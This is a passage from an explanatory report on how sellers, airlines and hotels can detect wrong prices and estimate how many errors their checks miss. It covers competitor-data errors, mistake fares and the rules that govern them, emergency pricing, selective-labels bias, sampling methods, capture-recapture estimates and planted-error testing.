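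Suppose the kettle shop matches its cheapest competitor and buys a daily file of competitors' prices. The company that compiles the file confuses the kettle with a smaller model that sells for $27, so the repricer cuts the price from $30 to $27. The new price equals the competitor's price on record, and the 10% drop is well under the shop's 30% threshold. With the normal values used earlier, the Gaussian score is 0.7, while correct items average 3, so the wrong price looks more ordinary than most correct ones.

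The error becomes harder to find with time. After 30 days at $27, the kettle's 60-day average is $28.50, and after 60 days it is $27. From then on, the wrong price also matches the average. If the shop sells ten kettles a day and the lower price attracts no extra customers, it loses about $11,000 a year.

More comparisons help only if the figures come from separate sources. Suppose two sources are each wrong about 1% of products. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 1 product in 10,000. If their errors all come from the same data supplier, both will be wrong about 1 product in 100.

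Competitors' prices may also depend on the shop's own price. If a mistyped cost puts the kettle on sale for $18, a competitor's repricer may follow it down to $17.99. The next day's test compares $18 with $17.99 and does not flag the price. To avoid this, the shop can compare each new price with what competitors charged before the shop changed its own.

Ramakrishnan and Li write that many of the data sources behind Walmart's prices are error-prone and that some are outside the company's control. They count a wrong competitor price as a real error even when the item's own price is right, because it could affect prices later.

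A shop's data may list a competitor's kettle at $13 instead of $31, but also as out of stock, so the repricer ignores it. A reviewer who checks only the shop's $30 price and $20 cost finds nothing to correct. When the competitor restocks, the repricer starts using the $13 and cuts the shop's price as far as the floor allows. To catch the error before then, the reviewer has to check the record's model, pack size and price against the competitor's page.

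The missing cost update from earlier, which left $20 on record for a kettle that now costs $35, has a similar effect. If competitors did receive the update and now charge $45, the Gaussian score rises only to 4.2, which is too low to trigger a flag if the threshold is 12.

The shop's accounts department has better evidence, because it has just paid $14,000 for 400 kettles that the pricing software values at $8,000. Comparing each invoice with the cost on record would reveal the error as soon as the invoice arrives, without any statistics. The invoice shows what the shop pays, even if the distributor's cost file is wrong.

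### Rises that all competitors share

A comparison with competitors can't reveal a price rise that they all share. The best evidence that pricing software can contribute to such rises comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how stations' margins changed after the software became widely available in 2017.

Nobody had a list of the stations that used the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread. The stations that adopted it may already have differed from the others, for instance by being better run. To allow for this, the researchers based their estimates on adoption by a station's headquarters, which depends less on conditions at any single station.

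In the 2021 version of their paper, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations that had competitors. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. In an earlier working paper, they found that in markets with just two stations, margins didn't change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, conclude more cautiously that adoption may have softened competition. The researchers inferred which stations used the software and did not observe what the algorithms did, so they can't establish how the margins rose.

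A 28% rise in margin can mean a very small rise in price. Suppose both stations in a town buy petrol at €1.32 a litre and sell it at €1.40, a margin of 8 cents. If both raise their margin by 28%, to about 10.2 cents, the price rises by 1.6%, to about €1.42. No sensible test would flag that change at either station, and the two stations' prices still match.

Comparing each station's margin over the wholesale price with its margin before the software arrived reveals the change. A station owner may welcome it, but a chain that advertises low prices may not, and its lawyers would probably want to know if its software had stopped undercutting a rival.

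### Errors that enter after the check

An airline's fare passes through several systems before a customer sees it. La Opinión's *Tarifas error* (2026) lists the common causes of what travellers call mistake fares: a currency conversion error, a missing tax or surcharge, a fare loaded into the wrong class, or an unusual combination of flights.

Suppose a base fare of $300 passes an airline's test. The website should add a $400 surcharge and $90 in taxes, for a total of $790. If it omits the surcharge, the customer pays $390, even though the base fare is what the airline intended.

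The size of a currency error depends on the exchange rate. At 6.5 Danish kroner to the dollar, a $6,500 first-class ticket should cost 42,250 kroner. If the website divides by 6.5 instead of multiplying, it charges 1,000 kroner, or about $154. With the euro at $1.05, a €1,000 ticket should cost $1,050, and the same mistake gives $952. People would share the first price widely online within an hour, but the second looks like an ordinary sale.

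United Airlines had a conversion error on 11 February 2015 that, according to the travel site MileValue, produced first-class tickets between Europe and the United States for $100. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Office of Aviation Enforcement and Proceedings Determination Regarding United Airlines Mistaken Fare* (2015), the fares appeared on United's Danish website, and only people who gave Denmark as their billing country could buy them. A check of the prices on the American website would therefore have found nothing wrong. United did not honour the tickets, and thousands of buyers complained to the Department within two weeks.

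The Department took no action against United. It reasoned that the airline had not marketed the fares to people in the United States, and that most buyers had acted in bad faith, since some had falsely claimed a Danish billing address to get the low price.

Gulf News' *Qantas blunder gives lucky fliers first class seats for 85% discount* reports that on 22 August 2024 Qantas mistakenly sold return first-class tickets between the United States and Australia for less than A$5,000, when similar tickets cost between A$20,000 and A$29,000. Customers bought 300 of them within eight hours. Qantas blamed a coding error and moved the buyers to business class, where it said the price they had paid was still about 65% below normal.

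That discount implies a normal business-class fare of about A$14,000, so first class was on sale for roughly a third of the price of business class. A rule that a better cabin may not cost less than a worse one on the same flight would have caught the error if the airline had applied it to the prices on its website.

The speed of the sales was another warning. Three hundred tickets in eight hours is one every 96 seconds. Suppose Qantas normally sold ten such tickets a day, at random times, and raised a flag whenever it sold five within an hour. At that morning's rate, the fifth sale would have come after about eight minutes. In normal trading, chance alone would raise the flag in about one hour in 13,500, or roughly once every year and a half. False alarms would be more frequent in practice because families book several seats at once, but an airline could reduce them by counting bookings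 instead of tickets.

### Who notices first

Customers often find a mistake fare before the airline does. The Which? article *How to find ‘error fares’ on long-haul flights* explains that some websites scan for such fares and send them to their members at once. It advises readers not to tell the airline before booking, because the airline would probably correct the price. Customers who notice an error therefore have a reason not to report it until they have a ticket.

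One such service, Going, found a return ticket from Seattle to Tokyo for $196, when it would have expected to see about $1,100. Its staff then searched more widely and found unusually low fares to Tokyo from eight American cities, which suggests a common cause. The airline honoured the tickets, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Mistake airfares can save travelers hundreds of dollars on flights*.

The fare-alert service Going sent its members 13 mistake fares in 12 months. They lasted about five hours on average, and airlines honoured 11 of them. Going counts only the fares it found, so it probably missed errors that airlines corrected within minutes, and the five-hour average may overstate how long a typical error lasts.

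Small errors are probably missing too. Going's flight expert, Derek Cann, says that a difference of about $100 isn't a mistake, whereas one of almost $1,000 is. That works for bargain hunters, but an airline can't rely on them to find a $1,050 ticket priced at $952, and they won't be interested in fares that are mistakenly too high.

To find these errors, an airline has to look up the price as a customer would. Software can search for a few hundred flights on each national website, convert each total back into the original currency and compare it with the fare the airline approved, plus taxes and surcharges. A tolerance of 2% would allow for exchange-rate movements and still catch the $952 ticket, which is 9% too cheap. Cann says mistakes tend to occur when an airline adds routes or updates its systems, so the software should search right after such changes as well as at regular intervals.

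### What a US airline owes the buyers

A 2011 federal rule forbids sellers of air travel to or from the United States to raise the price once the customer has paid in full. The eCFR's *Prohibition on post-purchase price increase*, current to August 2026, exempts government taxes and fees but not mistakes. In 2012 the Department of Transportation told airlines that the rule also covered mistaken fares, and generally made them honour the tickets.

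Sahr and Derco (2013), in *Airlines Need Protections Too*, objected that sellers in other industries can generally cancel sales that result from pricing mistakes. Their most recent example was a one-way first-class fare from Yangon to Montreal that accidentally went on public sale in September 2012 and affected numerous airlines.

The U.S. Department of Transportation reversed its position in May 2015. Under its *Enforcement Policy Regarding Mistaken Fares*, it does not enforce the rule against an airline that proves the fare was a mistake, refunds the ticket, and repays any reasonable, actual and verifiable expenses that buyers took on because of it, such as a hotel room they can't cancel.

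The Department called this policy temporary, pending a final rule on mistaken fares, but deferred the question in its 2016 passenger-protection rule (Cozen O'Connor, *U.S. DOT Issues New Air Travel Consumer Protection Rulemaking Initiatives*). The policy still applies after more than ten years. The Department's passenger guide, *Buying a Ticket*, says that airlines may cancel mistaken fares on these terms but must also refund optional services. In July 2026 the Department proposed withdrawing nine older guidance documents on fare advertising, but the list in *Enhancing Flexibility of Air Fare Price Advertising* (2026) doesn't include the policy on mistaken fares.

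The policy describes a mistaken fare only as one that is usually "substantially lower" than the airline intended, with no percentage. Cranky Flier's *The DOT Temporarily Stops Penalizing Airlines for Mistake Fares*, by a former airline pricing analyst, calls it vague. An airline could easily prove that a $100 first-class ticket was a mistake, but might struggle with the $952 ticket. It should therefore keep a dated record of every fare it approves, which it can also use as the benchmark for the website searches.

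There is also no deadline for cancelling, according to The Points Guy's *The Comprehensive Guide to Canceled Mistake Fares*, but waiting costs the airline money. Suppose 1,000 people buy a mistaken fare. If 50 of them have booked a non-refundable $300 hotel room by the next morning, the airline owes $15,000 on top of the refunds. If 400 have booked one by two weeks later, it owes $120,000.

Honouring the tickets can cost less than it appears to. An airline that sells a thousand tickets to Tokyo at $196 instead of $1,100 seems to lose $904,000. But if it would otherwise have sold only 100 of those seats, it has taken in $196,000 instead of $110,000. It has to pay taxes and the cost of carrying 900 more people out of the difference. This may be one reason why airlines honoured most of the fares that Going found. On a flight that would have sold out anyway, the airline would lose close to the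 full amount.

### Prices that are unacceptable in the circumstances

One Tuesday afternoon, a hotel that normally charges $140 gets far more bookings than forecast. Nearby hotels are filling up and raising their rates, so the revenue management system raises this hotel's rate to $350. The increase is good for the hotel if a band has just announced a concert, but it may bring negative news coverage if the guests are fleeing a wildfire.

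The system receives the same figures for the wildfire night and the concert night, so no threshold for bookings, occupancy or competitors' rates can flag one without flagging the other. A price ceiling can't separate them either, since a $400 ceiling would allow both rates and a $200 ceiling would block both.

There is a serious economic case for charging $350 even during the fire. Suppose the hotel has 100 rooms left, and families who would take two rooms at $140 would make do with one at $350. At the lower rate, the first 50 families fill the hotel, while at the higher rate 100 families can have a room each. High prices also encourage people to provide more, for instance by opening a wing closed for the winter or putting a larger plane on a route out of the area. If sellers knew they could never charge more in an emergency, fewer would keep spare rooms or generators ready for one.

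However, the families who get the rooms are those who can pay $350, and they may not be the ones who need them most. Hardly anyone can add rooms by tonight, so most of the additional $210 passes from the guests to the hotel. The hotel could also house 100 families at $140 by limiting each to one room. The case for higher prices is therefore weakest on the first night and stronger in a shortage that lasts for weeks, when there is time to add rooms.

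If the hotel is in a US state that limits emergency price increases to 10% and applies that limit to hotels, the most it can legally charge is $154. Software can enforce the limit only if someone has told it that there is an emergency and what the rate was beforehand.

People can set price limits in response to outside news, as United did when Spirit Airlines cancelled its flights. *United Offers Support for Spirit Airlines Customers and Employees* (Kinzelman, 2026) announced on 2 May that people whose flights Spirit had cancelled could buy one-way tickets at capped prices for two weeks. The cap was $199 for most flights and $299 for longer ones. Buyers had to give their Spirit confirmation number and show that they had paid for travel between 2 and 16 May.

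A revenue management system would raise fares after the same event, because demand rises and a low-fare competitor disappears. With a bid price of $320, it would close a $199 fare. A test for unusually low prices might flag the $199 as an error. The announcement is also an advertisement for United, and it omits how many capped tickets were available and what other passengers paid. But it shows that the decision depended on facts that pricing data don't normally contain, including which passengers held a Spirit ticket.

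The signal for a review therefore has to come from outside the pricing data. It could be an official declaration of emergency, a storm warning, a competitor's announcement that it has stopped flying, or a call from the front desk. Somebody then has to list the hotels, flights or products affected. In the wildfire, a regional manager could enter the affected postcodes and the date the fire started. The software would then hold any rate higher than the last one set before that date until a named person approved it. The rule should expire after about three days unless the manager renews it.

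This method raises false alarms too. If the warning covers a whole state, the system may hold a concert-night price increase at a hotel 300 miles from the fire. If that hotel sells 20 rooms at $140 before anyone approves $350, it loses $4,200. A chain can limit this loss by drawing the area narrowly and having someone on call who can approve a rate within minutes.

Online shops can list in advance the products people need in emergencies, such as generators, torches and bottled water, but some emergencies involve products that nobody thought to include. Suppose a city tells residents to boil tap water, and kettles sell out. Competitors raise their prices as stock runs low, and the repricer follows them from $30 to $42, which is below the $45 ceiling. Delivery addresses would show that almost all the buyers live in one city, but the repricer doesn't use them. Unless someone at the shop has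 heard about the water, the rise looks like ordinary strong demand.

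## Checking the prices that nobody reviewed

A seller's records won't identify any of these errors unless somebody happens to notice them. After two months of live use, Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported that they could not measure recall because "we do not actually know about existing anomalies".

### What reviewed flags can't teach

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, describes the same problem in bail decisions. Only defendants whom a judge releases can fail to return for trial. They aren't a random sample of defendants, so a model's results for them are poor evidence about everyone else. Similarly, a shop usually learns that a price was wrong only if someone reviewed it, and people review the prices that the software flags.

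Suppose the shop's model never flags missing cost updates, such as the one that left $20 on record for a $35 kettle. Reviewers never see these cases, so the training data contain none marked as errors and may even include some marked as correct prices. Ramakrishnan and colleagues took their correct examples from the catalogue, expecting that a very small number would be wrong. Retraining on these data improves the model mainly on the kinds of error it already finds.

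Evaluation also suffers because the data come from the decision system that people want to improve, as D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

Statisticians can often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the cases it underrepresents. If reviewers look at one in ten prices of some kind, each reviewed price counts ten times. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this requires every case to have some chance of entering the sample. With a fixed threshold, prices below it have no chance of review, so weighting can't correct for their absence.

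*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) studies the same problem in insurance. Insurers typically investigate the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. In the paper's simulations, a model that learned only from those claims could fail to reach the right answer however many it saw. Choosing claims at random, with each claim's chance of being chosen proportional to its predicted chance of fraud, appeared to solve this, though the paper doesn't prove that it always will.

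When errors are rare, that remedy takes many reviews away from the prices most likely to be wrong. In the shop from the first section, 60 of the 200 flagged prices were wrong, as were 40 of the 99,800 unflagged prices. If the model's predictions matched those error rates, 60 of every 100 reviews would go to flagged prices and 40 to the rest. Those reviews would find about 18 errors, compared with 30 if all 100 went to flagged prices. Reserving only five of every 100 reviews for unflagged prices would reduce the number of errors found by just 1.5. At 100 reviews a day, though, finding one error among the unflagged prices would take about 500 days on average.

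### Random samples of unflagged prices

A random sample of unflagged prices is more useful for estimating the number of missed errors than for finding them. Suppose a shop's reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged prices and find none wrong. If a share p of all unflagged prices were wrong, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of all unflagged prices are wrong.

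If people check a large sample of n prices and find no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n, a rule that *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Checking 3,000 prices therefore gives a limit of 0.1%, which at a million price changes a day still allows up to 1,000 wrong prices a day. To lower the limit to 10 a day, people would have to check 300,000 prices without finding an error.

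The limit also holds only if the people checking prices recognise every error they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to research on the side effects of treatments, advises readers who see a count of zero to ask how thorough the search was. If the checkers recognise only half the errors, the limit doubles to 0.2%. Checking 3,000 prices takes 25 hours at 30 seconds each, or 250 hours at a more realistic five minutes.

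A sample of prices from one quiet Tuesday would miss errors caused by a faulty supplier file that arrives on another morning. Checking 60 prices a week would spread about 3,000 checks over a year, but the result would be an average that could hide one very bad day.

Measuring recall takes far more work than setting an upper limit. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that a simple random sample needs about

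N = R(1 − R) / (w²ε)

prices, where R is the recall, ε is the base rate and w is the standard error, a measure of how far the estimate typically lies from the truth. With a recall of 60%, a base rate of 0.1% and a standard error of 5 percentage points, N is 96,000. At 30 seconds each, that is 800 hours of checking for a figure that could still be 10 points too high or too low.

Checking unflagged cases can be worth more than improving the test. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of US food-benefit payments. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target, even with software that flagged every error it could detect. When staff also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 25 reached it, even though the software flagged only 60% of the detectable errors. This result depends on the assumption that the software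 can't detect some types of error at all, but price tests have the same limitation.

In the same simulation, a flagged case got no ordinary review afterwards, so any error the first reviewer failed to correct stayed in place. A shop's sample should therefore include prices whose flags a reviewer has closed.

### Sampling by value and by score

A simple random sample gives a slow-selling cable the same chance of being checked as a best-selling television. Suppose a shop's 100,000 unflagged prices cover $10 million of expected sales before the next check. A thousand popular products account for $8,000 each, and the other 99,000 share the remaining $2 million, or about $20 each. A random sample of 3,000 would include only about 30 popular products. Even if the sample contained no errors, 100 of the unflagged prices could still be wrong. If those were all for popular products, they would affect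 $800,000 of sales.

Auditors often use monetary unit sampling instead, which gives every dollar the same chance of selection. A $1,000 amount is then four times as likely to be sampled as a $250 amount, as HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling* explains.

The shop can do this by listing its products with their expected sales, keeping a running total, and selecting each product that takes the total past a multiple of $3,333. This selects all thousand popular products and about 600 of the others, so people check 1,600 prices instead of 3,000. If they find no wrong prices, the 95% upper limit on expected sales at wrong prices is about $10,000, instead of $800,000.

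The shop must calculate expected sales from each product's usual price. Otherwise, a $400 console mistakenly priced at $1 would count for very little and would probably not enter the sample. The loss can also exceed the $10,000, because at $1 the shop may sell a year's supply of consoles in an hour.

The shop could also check more of the prices just below the threshold, where errors are more common. In the earlier example with 144 errors, a threshold of 12 leaves 50 errors without a flag:

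| Score | Unflagged prices | Errors | Prices checked | Errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 12 | 1,000 | 30 | 500 | 15 |
| Below 8 | 98,720 | 20 | 2,500 | 0.5 |

A simple random sample of 3,000 would find only 1.5 errors on average. To estimate the total from the divided sample, the shop counts each error in the upper group twice, because it checked half the group, and each error in the lower group about 39 times. The standard error of the estimate falls from about 41 errors to about 29. That is still large for a true total of 50, because the 20 errors with low scores are as hard to find as before.

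*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a larger improvement in a simulation for the Reserve Bank of Australia. Drawing 60 cases from each of ten groups, instead of sampling at random, cut the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. The classifier's recall was 95%, so it missed few cases. Recall is harder to estimate for a price test that misses a third of the errors.

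Marchant and Rubinstein go further and let the software change the sampling rates as the verdicts come in. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in six of seven tests.

*FAA Framework* (2025) reports that systems that detect card fraud routinely send a random subset of transactions for manual review, to find new patterns that the models miss. Borderline cases are also a good place to look for errors. In the same study, a language model investigated the 1,500 transactions closest to the threshold, out of about 500,000, which raised the F1 score by almost 9% on both datasets. But fraud that looks completely ordinary isn't near the threshold, so random checks are still necessary.

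### Comparing two separate checks

A shop can also estimate its missed errors from the overlap between two checks of the same prices. Suppose a statistical test finds 60 errors, a comparison with invoices finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The test found 30 of the 50 errors on the invoice list, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all errors, the total is

60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The two checks together found 80 different errors (60 + 50 − 30), so an estimated 20 remain. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations, and epidemiologists use it to count patients who are missing from medical records. *Hepatitis A surveillance* gives a formula for a 95% range, which puts the total between about 84 and 115, so both checks missed about 4 to 35 errors.

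*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists four conditions for such an estimate. Applied to prices, both checks must cover the same prices over the same period, the shop must be able to tell which errors appear on both lists, the checks must be independent of each other, and all errors must be equally likely to appear on a given list.

The last condition rarely holds, and the estimate can then be far too low. Suppose half of 100 errors are easy to find and half are hard. Each check finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, so each finds 50 errors, and about 41 are on both lists. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Since the checks found 59 different errors, the shop would conclude that they missed two, when they actually missed 41.

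The estimate leaves out any kind of error that neither check can detect. For example, two statistical tests that use the recorded cost will both miss a cost that is out of date, so a comparison with invoices is a better second check.

Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If the second team skips prices that already have a flag, the overlap will be small and the shop will seem to have missed far more errors than it did. The overlap may also be small because the checks look for different problems. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human and AI reviewers of research papers mostly flagged different paragraphs.

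*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because with only two you can't tell whether they depend on each other. For software inspections, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum at four inspectors. Few shops have that many separate checks. When a shop uses two checks that share data, its estimate of missed errors is probably a minimum.

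Walmart's known errors also came from two sources, its staff and its detection system. But staff recorded most of theirs before the support team began its reviews, and the company reports no overlap, so its figures can't support this calculation.

### Planting errors

The shop can also measure recall by inserting known errors and counting how many the test flags. It copies a day's data, changes some costs and prices, and runs the test on the copy, which isn't connected to the website. To check whether holds work, it can plant errors on dummy products in the live system, as long as customers can't order those products. In either case, the shop must keep the planted errors out of the training data and the average past prices.

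The result depends on which errors the shop plants. Suppose it plants 50 mistyped costs and 50 missing cost updates, and the test flags 45 of the first kind and 5 of the second. Measured recall is 50%. But if missing updates are four times as common as mistyped costs in practice, recall on real errors is 26%. The shop should therefore report recall separately for each kind of error, and note that the test covers only the kinds it thought to plant.

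Tests outside pricing show similar differences. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of the 90 mistakes that researchers had inserted into research papers. It found 67% of the mistakes in mathematics and 54% of those in cross-references, but with so few mistakes of each kind, this gap could be due to chance. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, one system found just 20% of the planted errors in papers' claims.

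That benchmark counts an error as found only if the reviewer quotes the altered passage and explains what is wrong with it. Pricing needs an equally strict rule, because flagging the kettle does little good if the reviewer corrects its price but leaves the wrong cost in place. If the test flags 60% of the planted errors and reviewers correct 80% of those, the process corrects only 48% of the planted errors.

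### Replaying past incidents

A shop with a record of past incidents can test which ones a different threshold would have caught. The test has to use the data as they were at the time. If staff have since corrected the kettle's cost from $12 to $20, a test on today's data won't include the error.

The shop also has to replay ordinary days to count the extra flags. Suppose it has 50 incidents from the past two years. Lowering the threshold from 30% to 15% would have flagged 32 of them instead of 20, but it would also have raised the number of flags from 200 to 1,100 a day. At $4 a review, the extra flags would have cost about $2.6 million over the two years. The lower threshold would have paid for itself only if the 12 additional incidents had cost more than about $219,000 each on average.

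A replay can also compare other settings. Sartipi and colleagues ran their language-model system on the same labelled products, giving it three, seven or twelve similar products for comparison. Recall was 0.13 with three, 0.38 with seven and 0.29 with twelve. The test had perhaps only eight overpriced products, so these differences amount to one or two products, which is too few to choose a setting.

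A replay uses only incidents that somebody found, so it has the same bias as the training data. Walmart measured its 94% recall in testing on what was in effect a replay of known errors. A shop that chooses its threshold by replaying old incidents should test it on more recent ones, because a threshold that suits one set of incidents will usually do worse on the next.

### Warning signs outside the price test

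Order volumes can reveal errors that the price test missed. A sudden run of orders for one item may mean that its price is too low, as with the Qantas tickets, and a sudden stop may mean that it is too high. If a kettle that normally sells ten a day sells none for a day, something is almost certainly wrong, though the cause may be a broken web page. A day without orders is normal for a product that sells once a month.

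Sartipi and colleagues list customer service contacts as one consequence of pricing errors. Help-desk staff should be able to mark a complaint as a possible wrong price and send it straight to the pricing team. Customers rarely complain when a price is too low, so complaints mainly reveal overpricing.

A fall in the number of flags is also a warning. If a shop normally gets about 200 flags a day and one day gets three, a failure in the test or its data is far more likely than an end to the errors. Walmart's Gaussian score leaves out the term for any missing figure, so losing a data feed lowers the scores. The kettle with the mistyped cost scored 19.39, but without the competitor's price it would have scored 11.85, just under a threshold of 12.

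A system that always sends reviewers the 20 worst cases will hide such a failure, because the list is the same length every day. The shop should therefore count the prices above the threshold before it cuts the list to 20, and record how many figures are missing.

### Published audits

A short search of research papers found no published audit in which a seller, airline or hotel used one of these methods to estimate the missed errors in a live pricing system. The search didn't cover reports by companies or regulators, so such audits may exist.

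The nearest example is the Walmart developers' recheck of 100 rejected alerts, but all of those prices had already been flagged. Sartipi and colleagues ran their system on 5,400 products without human labels, so the results show the share it flagged but not the share that was wrong. *Lines and Ladders* (2026) reports a manual audit of a sample from a retail pricing system, but the audit checked how the software grouped products, not whether their prices were right.

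### Figures an operator should be able to produce

Someone who has to decide whether to rely on a review process can ask for these figures:

- The time from when a price went wrong to its correction, for the typical case and for the slowest tenth. The clock should start at the error, not at the flag. Errors that nobody has found are missing from this figure, so it will look better than it should.
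- The share of flags that staff have resolved, and the age of those still open. At Walmart the share was 31% after two months.
- The precision of the flags, with a second reviewer's verdict on a sample that includes both confirmed errors and false alarms.
- The estimated number of missed errors and the sales they affect, as a range, with the date, size and method of the sample.
- The share of planted errors that the test flagged and the share that reviewers corrected, for each kind of error.
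- The number of prices above the threshold each day, next to the usual number.
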